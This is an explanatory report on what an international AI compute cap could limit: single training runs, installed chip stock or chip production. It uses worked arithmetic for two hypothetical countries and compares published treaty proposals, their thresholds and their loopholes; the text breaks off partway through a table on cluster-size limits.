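# What an international AI compute cap should limit: training runs, installed compute or chip production

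## What could an international compute cap limit?

An international compute cap is an agreement between states to limit the computing power, or "compute", that goes into artificial intelligence. The main quantities it could limit are the size of the largest training run, the total computing capacity a country has installed, and the capacity of the AI chips that factories make each year. These are linked, but a limit on one leaves a good deal of freedom in the other two.

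A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It includes pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and post-training, in which developers refine the result. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers or actions. Many chips can do both training and inference, which is one reason the choice of what to limit matters.

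### Why compute is a candidate

AI development needs algorithms, data, skilled people and compute. Anyone who has an algorithm or a dataset can copy it at almost no cost, and the copying may leave no trace. Compute, however, comes from machines that somebody has to build, ship, house and power.

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors specialised for the calculations that train and run AI models. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, cost $34,000 at release. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centers had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak electricity demand of New York State.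 It is hard to amass hundreds of thousands of these chips without leaving traces such as invoices, buildings and power lines.

Few firms can make advanced AI chips. According to Epoch AI, TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory they need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on the silicon. The main exception is China's Huawei, whose Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Limiting TSMC's output would therefore restrict American supply much more than Chinese supply.

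Governments already regulate AI through compute. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and several governments impose extra obligations on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. But compute is only an input, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it.

### The three quantities and their units

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A limit on training runs would therefore be a rule like "no run above 10^27 FLOP".

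FLOP/s, easily confused with FLOP, measures speed in operations per second. It can describe a chip, a cluster of chips or a country's whole stock of chips. FLOP are to FLOP/s as kilometres are to kilometres per hour.

Installed compute, or the stock, is the total capacity of a country's working AI chips at a given time. Chip production, or output, is the AI chip capacity manufactured in a year. Both could be stated in FLOP/s, but the figures run to 22 digits, so analysts usually convert different chips into multiples of the H100, called H100-equivalents (H100e). The stock is then measured in H100e and production in H100e per year.

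Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. In the database's sales tables, Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.77 of an H100, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, as only 0.15. A treaty that counted chips instead of capacity would treat all of these alike. China, for example, holds about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, as 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* from Epoch AI's import data.

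One weakness of the H100e as a legal unit is that a chip's throughput depends on the number format. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, the figure used in the calculations below, and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, because halving the precision roughly doubles throughput. A developer who trained in 8-bit arithmetic could therefore perform about twice as many operations with the same chips in the same time, so a treaty would have to fix the number format or specify how to convert between formats.

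The unit also doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, which matter a lot for running models as agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. A country could keep its H100e total flat and still run many more agents by replacing old chips with new ones that have better memory.

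### How the quantities are connected

Two relations join the three quantities. The first links production to the stock:

Next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − retirement rate) + production + net imports

The retirement rate is the share of the installed stock that fails or that owners withdraw each year. Net imports are the chips a country buys from abroad minus those it sells abroad. The second relation links the stock to training runs:

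Run size = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Two imaginary countries illustrate the arithmetic. The leader has 10 million H100e and adds 8 million a year. The laggard has 1 million and adds half a million a year. In both, 20% of the stock retires each year and training runs reach 40% utilisation. Each country makes its own chips, and neither trades. The numbers are round and roughly in proportion to those for the United States and China, but they are not estimates for either country.

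With no agreement, after one year the leader has 10 × 0.8 + 8 = 16 million H100e and the laggard has 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 million. The leader's advantage widens from 10:1 to about 12:1.

If each country puts a tenth of its present stock into a single 100-day run (8.64 million seconds), the leader's run uses 10^6 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6 seconds, or about 3.5×10^27 FLOP. The laggard has a tenth as many chips, so its run uses about 3.5×10^26 FLOP.

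| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Installed compute now | 10 million H100e | 1 million H100e |
| Added each year | 8 million H100e | 0.5 million H100e |
| Installed compute after one year | 16 million H100e | 1.3 million H100e |
| Run on a tenth of the present stock for 100 days | 3.5×10^27 FLOP | 3.5×10^26 FLOP |

In the second relation, a developer can substitute time for chips. Half the chips running for twice as long give the same total, provided the developer is willing to wait and the hardware doesn't become obsolete first. The laggard could match the leader's run by using its whole stock for 100 days, but it would have no chips left for inference or other research during that time.

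Solving the same relation for time gives the breakout time, the arms control term for how long a party that abandons the agreement needs to complete a forbidden training run. If the treaty forbids runs above 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of the leader's stock would reach that size in about 29 days. A tenth of the laggard's stock would take 289 days, and all of it would take about 29.

For a laggard, net imports can outweigh everything else. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argued against looser export controls, considered a US sale of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026. Those chips would exceed what China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the same shipment would leave the hypothetical laggard with 4.3 million H100e after a year instead of 1.3 million. If the chips came out of the leader's own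 supply, the leader would have 13 million and its advantage would shrink to 3:1. A cap on production alone would not prevent this kind of transfer, because it requires no extra chips to be made.

### Current figures

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. If the cumulative total grew 2.6-fold a year, as in Li's estimate, it would reach about 39 million H100e around the end of 2026.

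These totals count chips sold, whereas a treaty would presumably count working chips. Epoch AI tracks deliveries, which can precede installation, and does not subtract retired chips. Including retired chips has little effect for now, because when sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the last two years account for 1 − 1/2.5², or 84%, of the total ever sold. Retirements would matter far more under an agreement that stopped this growth. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the central estimate.

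The national split is less certain than the world total. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of the institute's findings, gives the United States 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute was 78%, according to 何. Applying the cumulative shares to the January total gives about 11 million H100e for the United States and 1.5 million for China, which is close to the imaginary pair, though the real totals have since risen well above it.

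Shares of 72% and 10% imply a ratio of American to Chinese compute of about 7:1. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put it between 9:1 and 12:1 in their April article *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.

Uncertainty about smuggling alone could substantially change estimates of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China illegally through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which suggests a total near 2 million. Varying only the smuggling figure across its range gives a total between 1.6 and 2.9 million. Estimates of China's domestic output also differ. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis said about 800,000.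 Negotiators who wanted to write the present balance into a treaty would first have to agree on how much compute each side has.

The gap is plainer in chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, TPUs alone would add the equivalent of 8 million H100s a year, as much as the hypothetical leader adds.

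The largest publicly known training run is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to an undated overview by Epoch AI. The overview also reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Larger runs may be undisclosed. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and if the largest runs had kept growing at that rate, they would have reached about 5×10^27 FLOP by December 2026. This is an extrapolation, but the hardware for such a run exists. In Epoch AI's data on single sites, the Colossus 2 data center in Tennessee was due to reach 1.1 million H100e in July 2026, slightly more than the tenth of the leader's stock in the example above. In China, Alibaba's Zhangbei site has about 130,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page gives 81,000 for Huawei's center in Inner Mongolia. The tenth of the laggard's stock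 in the example, 100,000 H100e, falls between the two.

### Four ways to set the limit

Choosing a quantity still leaves open how much of it each party may have. Four kinds of rule come up most often:

- A freeze holds each party at its level on a set date.
- A common ceiling, also called a parity ceiling, sets the same maximum for every party.
- A fixed ratio sets one party's limit as a constant multiple of the other's.
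- Headroom means that the limit lies above a party's present level by a stated amount or percentage, which leaves room to grow.

Any of these rules can apply to training runs, installed compute or chip production, and the same rule can favour the leader when applied to one quantity and the laggard when applied to another.

Fixed ratios already appear in American export policy, where the United States sets them without China's consent. Phillips-Robins and Tan describe a rule of January 2026 that lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States, which could allow as many as 2 million sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, wanted to permit exports only while total American data-center compute exceeded China's by at least 10 to 1. The rule sets a ratio of sales, while Moolenaar's proposal sets a ratio of stocks,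 and sales at 2:1 would gradually reduce a 10:1 lead in stocks. Phillips-Robins and Tan favour a target stock ratio of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1.

### Where the debate stands

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a compute cap as such. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction.

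Lifland and colleagues' own measures for the United States mostly govern what companies do with the compute they have. One would require a company to devote, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety work done in the open. Another would bar companies from automating AI research with any model that finished training less than about nine months earlier. Such rules could replace a cap on training runs, installed compute or chip production, or possibly accompany one. They need auditors with extensive access inside the companies, which Lifland and colleagues think the US government could arrange at home with little preparation. Such access is much harder to get between rival states, which is a large part of why limits on things outsiders can count are appealing.

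By mid-September 2026, worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The United States and China then had no agreement in force to limit training runs, installed compute or chip production.

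## What does a limit on single training runs restrict?

A limit on training runs caps the FLOP that anyone may use to produce one model. It leaves a country free to own any number of chips and to run finished models on them. Because the size of a run is known roughly in advance, a government can forbid the run before the model exists. A limit on capabilities would aim more directly at the danger, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it has been trained.

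### How to count the FLOP in a run

A developer can estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2×10^24 FLOP. An inspector can make a separate estimate from the chips and their running time, as in the earlier examples.

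The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. *Article IV* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same thresholds and sets out a procedure:

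- Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP starts, the state reports it to an international agency. The report includes the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the state gives agency staff supervised access to the data.
- If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, though the state can appeal.
- During the run, the agency may ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities.
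- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report or approval.

The state therefore makes the first estimate, and the agency checks it. The treaty's executive council can also grant exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars, and these exceptions may allow runs above 10^24.

It is harder to decide what belongs in the total. Suppose that a treaty forbids runs above 10^26 FLOP, and that an imaginary developer plans the following project:

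| Step | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6×10^25 | 6×10^25 |
| Post-training: updating the parameters | 1×10^25 | 7×10^25 |
| Post-training: generating the answers the model learns from | 2×10^25 | 9×10^25 |
| Running another model to write synthetic training data | 4×10^25 | 1.3×10^26 |
| Training the earlier model that the project started from | 5×10^25 | 1.8×10^26 |

The third row comes from reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training in which the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts is technically inference, but its only purpose is training. The project is legal if the treaty counts only the first three rows, but illegal if it also counts the synthetic data.

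California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, counts compute from the original training run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. MIRI's example agreement, explained in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, would let people keep using models that predate it, however large, and post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 (about 5×10^26 FLOP), that is 0.02% of the original compute.

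*Article IV* does not mention synthetic data. It also does not specify when several rounds of post-training count as one run, so a developer could try to put the same model through ten rounds of 9×10^22 FLOP each. The agency would have to approve each round and could refuse, but a clear rule would be better. The simplest rule is to keep one total for each model that counts all the compute used to produce its parameters, including the compute that generated its training data.

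Even this rule is hard to apply to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model belongs to a foreign competitor, the developer may not know how much compute went into it.

### Thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set a threshold, and the other four are mainly about verification. The proposal by Scher and colleagues is one of the four that set a threshold. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre). The last column of the table below assumes 40% utilisation, as in the earlier examples.

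| Proposal | Bans runs above | Requires approval or a licence above | H100s that reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no threshold | 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 |

A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would allow twice the compute used to train Grok 4, so it would have stopped no publicly known run, though it would probably stop the next ones. A ban above 10^24 FLOP would end the training of new frontier models, since Grok 4 used 500 times that much. Both Aguirre and Miotti et al. also set limits in FLOP/s, which work more like a limit on installed compute.

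### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Forecasts usually rely on scaling laws, which relate pre-training FLOP to how well a model predicts unseen text. This prediction score doesn't translate directly into abilities like designing a weapon or running a research project. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but both are improving quickly.

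MIRI also thinks that today's best models may be close to some dangerous capabilities. AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up the companies' own research. Because it is unclear how far off the danger is, MIRI argues that the right decision is to slow down. It also expected that any agreement would take one or two years to come into effect, and that better algorithms would by then allow a training run of 10^24 FLOP to produce a more capable model.

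A higher limit would be easier to monitor, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. MIRI says it chose not to give this consideration much weight. The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP is meant to keep hobbyists from breaking the rules by accident.

An obvious objection to a limit of 10^24 FLOP is that developers have already trained models with far more compute without causing a catastrophe, so the limit could instead match the compute used to train the largest existing model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk only above 10^25 FLOP, and SB 53 defines frontier models as those above 10^26, so MIRI would ban runs that neither law singles out.

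MIRI agrees that current models aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but argues that their record only shows what people could do with a given amount of compute at the time. A new run of the same size, with better algorithms and data, would produce a more capable model, and nobody knows how much more capable it would have to be to become dangerous. People could also keep using existing models, so a low limit gives up less than it first appears to.

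This reply holds as long as algorithms and data keep improving. But MIRI's agreement also restricts the research that improves them, and if those restrictions worked, the case for a 500-fold margin would weaken. MIRI more or less accepts this. It thinks solid predictions might become possible once progress on algorithms and data stalls, and its draft treaty lets a technical secretariat change the thresholds.

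### How well run size tracks capability

All of this assumes that bigger runs produce more capable models, and the evidence for that is fairly strong among models built in the same way. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared the time horizons of different-sized models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. Within each family, every tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor, and this relationship was about the same in both families.

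But both families date from 2024, before most developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning. Training compute seems to track capability much less closely across different kinds of models. MIRI counts DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as near the frontier of their time, with about 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP. Grok 4, from the same year, used roughly a hundred times as much.

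DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are reasoning models, which means their developers post-trained them to work through a problem at length before answering. Part of their performance therefore comes from post-training and part from the extra inference they use on each question. A treaty that limits training runs can count the post-training if it has a rule for doing so, but not the inference, which happens after the run is over. Users can also improve a finished model's results by giving it better tools or by having many copies work on the same problem.

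It is hard to quantify how much this has weakened the link between training compute and capability. MIRI lists the effects of post-training and inference compute among the known uncertainties of FLOP thresholds. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* still describes compute as strongly correlated with capability. Run size is probably still a good guide to which of two similar models is stronger, but a poor guide to what a model of a given size can do. A low limit with a separate cap on post-training, like MIRI's, can compensate for much of that error. A limit of 10^27 FLOP that counted only pre-training would miss much of what developers now do to improve their models.

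### The agreement around MIRI's limit

MIRI's run limit is part of a larger agreement and wouldn't work well without the rest of it. Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China find the world's existing AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100e in one place (about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices). The coalition would also track new chips from the factory and control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment.

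Chip tracking matters because a training run can reach 10^24 FLOP with few chips. A hidden site with 290 H100s could do it in 100 days. With only the 16 chips that the agreement leaves unmonitored, it would take 730 days by MIRI's calculation, or about five years at the lower speed and utilisation assumed in this report.

The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. Without the ban, developers would keep finding ways to train more capable models with 10^24 FLOP. Approved runs could use only algorithms from before the agreement. MIRI describes two remaining gambles: that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the old algorithms, and that 10^22 FLOP is not enough with any new ones developed in secret.

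Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead in AI and benefits from more capable systems. It would also risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. Writing in late 2025, they thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if implemented then, but that advances in AI could undermine it and that the political will for it did not exist.

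### What a run limit leaves free

A treaty that limited only the size of single training runs would leave three large activities unrestricted: inference, research experiments, and any number of runs below the limit.

The imaginary leader from the previous section has 10 million H100e. Over a year, at 40% utilisation, these chips perform 10^7 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15×10^7 seconds, or about 1.26×10^29 FLOP. That is enough for about 1,260 training runs at a limit of 10^26 FLOP each. The laggard, with 1 million H100e, could do about 126.

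| Limit on one run | Leader's maximum-size runs per year | Laggard's |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 126,000 | 12,600 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,260 | 126 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 126 | 13 |

Under the limit, the two countries' largest new models would be the same size, but the leader could do ten times as many training runs. The leader could test a thousand training methods at the full permitted size and keep the best. It could also train separate models for programming, biology and military planning. Because nothing restricts the stock of chips, the leader would have 16 million H100e after one year, enough for about 2,000 runs, while the laggard would have enough for about 160.

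In practice, both countries would use most of their chips to serve customers and to run the smaller experiments that lead to better algorithms, rather than for maximum-size runs. A run limit does not reduce the American advantage in compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an article for the research group Forethought, argues that this advantage gives the US more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel, and that it increasingly becomes a speed advantage as AI improves.

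Restricting large training runs may slow progress only a little if research continues. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to one pretraining run. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to project that this will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. A permanent limit would do more than a six-week delay, because developers could never make up for the missing run. But the result suggests that, in this model at least, most progress comes from research done between the big runs.

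### Capping the share of compute for research

Some people therefore want to limit research compute directly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay from June 2026, recommends a hard cap on the total compute that AI companies use for research and development, and a progressive tax on compute use below the cap. It keeps a limit on single training runs only in case companies find ways around the cap and the tax.

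In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) work out a version for the AI Futures Project. Companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish each category's share, and an independent auditor would check the result. The paper defines capabilities research as anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also has safety benefits. This includes experiments on algorithms, generating and filtering data, training stronger models, and the inference that supports all this. Synthetic data and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning therefore count, so it no longer matters much where one run ends and another begins.

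Larsen and Dean's example company initially uses 66% of its compute for capabilities, including 2% for customer traffic that it later trains on. Under pacing, the capabilities share falls to 20%, and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

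The estimate depends on how much less research compute companies would have, how much that would slow progress, and how soon the explosion would otherwise come. The following reconstruction uses other figures from the group's modelling and is not Larsen and Dean's own derivation.

1. Going from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4.
2. Progress slows by less than that. A company with less compute trains more slowly and discovers better algorithms more slowly, but it keeps its existing models, and the algorithms it does discover make each remaining FLOP more useful. In simulations with a version of the AI Futures Project's model, a tenfold cut makes the takeoff about six times slower (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times). If the effect scales smoothly, a 4.4-fold cut makes it about 3.2 times slower.
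3. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, gives July 2027 as the group's median forecast for AI that outperforms top experts at almost all cognitive work. That is six months after January 2027. At 3.2 times slower, the same progress takes about 19 months, which is a delay of about 13 months.

The range in step 2 gives a delay of between 7 and 17 months. The forecast in step 3 affects the result even more, and many people would consider July 2027 far too early. If the same progress would otherwise take two years, the same slowdown would add more than four years. The one-year estimate therefore depends mostly on how little time the group thinks is left.

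Larsen and Dean don't think a year is enough. They want to use it to put something more durable in place, such as MIRI's agreement. Lifland and colleagues see a further problem with any constant share, because most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. They would prefer to have it later, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. One alternative is a deployment lag, like their nine-month rule for models used in AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think compute caps are about as good as deployment lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

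There is also some disagreement about whether the compute for safety work has to come out of capabilities research. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who can take compute from customers instead. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking compute from customers early reduces the chance to 51%. The best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research does at most one percentage point better. But his regulator has to meet a deadline for each new capability, so we can learn little from the model about the long delays that MIRI or the AI Futures Project have in mind.

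A cap on shares has its own loopholes. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data, or train on the logs of its own customers, and record the compute as customer service. Lifland and colleagues would forbid both. A cap between countries would also be harder to audit, because auditors would need to see what each job on a rival's chips is for, whereas a run limit only requires them to know how large the job is.

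A percentage limit also allows more research compute as total compute rises. Fifteen percent of the leader's stock is 1.5 million H100e and 15% of the laggard's is 150,000, so the leader still has ten times as much research compute. And if a company's total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li estimates for world capacity, 15% of its new total would equal 66% of its original total after about a year and a half. To keep research compute below its original level for longer, a treaty would have to lower the percentage repeatedly or limit the number of chips.

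## What does a limit on installed compute restrict?

A limit on installed compute caps the total capacity of a country's working AI chips. Training, inference, research and ordinary business all draw on the same compute budget. For the imaginary leader, that budget is about 1.26×10^29 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation. Under a freeze, a country that wants to train more has to serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments.

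A limit on installed compute covers inference and research, which a limit on training runs leaves unrestricted. It also avoids arguments about how to count synthetic data, distillation and repeated post-training, because a chip counts the same whatever it is used for.

A limit on installed compute does not cap any single training run. If the leader put its whole stock into one run for 100 days, the run would use 3.5×10^28 FLOP, about 70 times as much as Grok 4. The laggard could use 3.5×10^27 FLOP over the same period. A country can also get more out of the chips it has. Better algorithms produce stronger models from the same compute, and raising utilisation from 40% to 60% would give a country 50% more usable compute.

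A freeze on installed compute might not constrain the leading AI companies for some time, because they could outbid other users for the existing supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's AI compute belongs to other users, and that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A company that started with a tenth of a frozen national stock could keep growing at that rate for about 20 months before it held the entire stock.

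### Which chips to count

A treaty first has to define an AI chip. American export rules score chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Its score is the same for 8-bit operations, because it does them twice as fast but the bit length is half as large.

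AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, counts any chip with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a TPP of at least 4 per square millimetre of silicon. This includes anything at least a quarter as efficient as an H100, as well as a few gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300.

Leaving out weaker consumer hardware probably matters little for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that memory limits and delays make hundreds of small chips far less useful than you would expect from their combined speed. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect that training methods that need little bandwidth between chips will make consumer hardware more useful to someone breaking an agreement. They leave open whether it could already be enough.

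Idle and retired chips need a rule too. Suppose a treaty freezes the leader at 10 million H100e but doesn't count chips taken out of service. If the leader retires and replaces 20% of its chips each year, or 2 million H100e, it could have another 10 million in storage after five years. If half of those still worked, it could increase its capacity by 50% as soon as it found the power to run them. A safer rule would count every chip until someone destroys it in front of an inspector. Counting every chip ever delivered would be too strict, because the leader could never replace a broken chip. At the same retirement rate, its working stock would fall to about 3.3 million H100e in five years.

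National totals also depend on whether compute is counted by location or by ownership. A data center in Malaysia owned by an American company counts toward Malaysia's total by location and America's by ownership.

### Chips, operations, memory or power

The simplest limit to write down is a number of chips, but it restrains a country with access to better chips surprisingly little. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, converts 50,000 H100s into about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 13,200 GB300s, with the same total TPP. One B200 is therefore worth 2.3 H100s, and one GB300 is worth 3.8. (The GB300's score probably owes a lot to its very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which helps more with inference than with training.)

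Suppose the leader's 10 million chips are all H100s and it now buys only B200s. The 8 million H100e it adds each year come to about 3.5 million B200s. Under a freeze on chip numbers, it can replace 3.5 million H100s with these B200s. It ends the year with 10 − 3.5 + 8 = 14.5 million H100e, compared with 16 million without an agreement.

The laggard does worse. If its factories make chips like Huawei's Ascend 910C, at 0.77 H100e each, it gains nothing by replacing an H100 early, so it replaces only the chips that retire. It ends the year with 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.95 million H100e. The leader's advantage grows from 10:1 to 15:1, more than it would have without a treaty.

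CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that, over a longer period, the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, or grows about 44% a year. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA chip production* estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If faster chips account for a factor of 1.44, greater numbers of chips account for the remaining factor of 1.6. Very roughly, a freeze on the number of chips would stop only the 1.6-fold growth.

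A limit on peak operations per second, in TPP or H100e, removes this loophole. The leader could still install B200s, but it would have to withdraw 2.3 H100s for each one. However, such a limit doesn't count memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory. Bandwidth often determines how fast a model generates text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 by operations but reads its memory about 20% faster, so a quota filled with H20s would run far more AI agents than one would expect from its H100e total. Separate ceilings on operations and on bandwidth would prevent this but make the treaty more complicated.

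Governments sometimes measure compute by electrical power instead. The UK Government's *Compute evidence annex* warns of a possible shortfall of 5 gigawatts by 2030. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100e with about 10 megawatts, which gives the leader about 10 gigawatts and the laggard 1. Power has the advantage that outsiders can estimate it without entering the data centre, but newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's compute grew fourfold while its power grew threefold. If it retired few chips over that period, its new capacity delivered about 1.5 times as much compute per watt as the old. At that efficiency, the leader could install its 8 million new H100e without using more power by switching off 5.3 million old ones.

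| What the treaty freezes | Leader's stock after one year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 million H100e |
| Number of chips | 14.5 million H100e |
| Electrical power | 12.7 million H100e |
| Peak operations per second | 10 million H100e |

### Limits on a single cluster

Some proposals limit the speed of a single cluster, meaning a group of chips connected closely enough to work on the same job. Koopmanschap and Barten list two such proposals, both of which also ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would forbid clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre would forbid clusters faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the limits equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The table again assumes 40% utilisation.

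| Proposal | Largest cluster | Largest run in 100 days | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10,000 H100s | 3.5×10^25 FLOP | 7.9 years |
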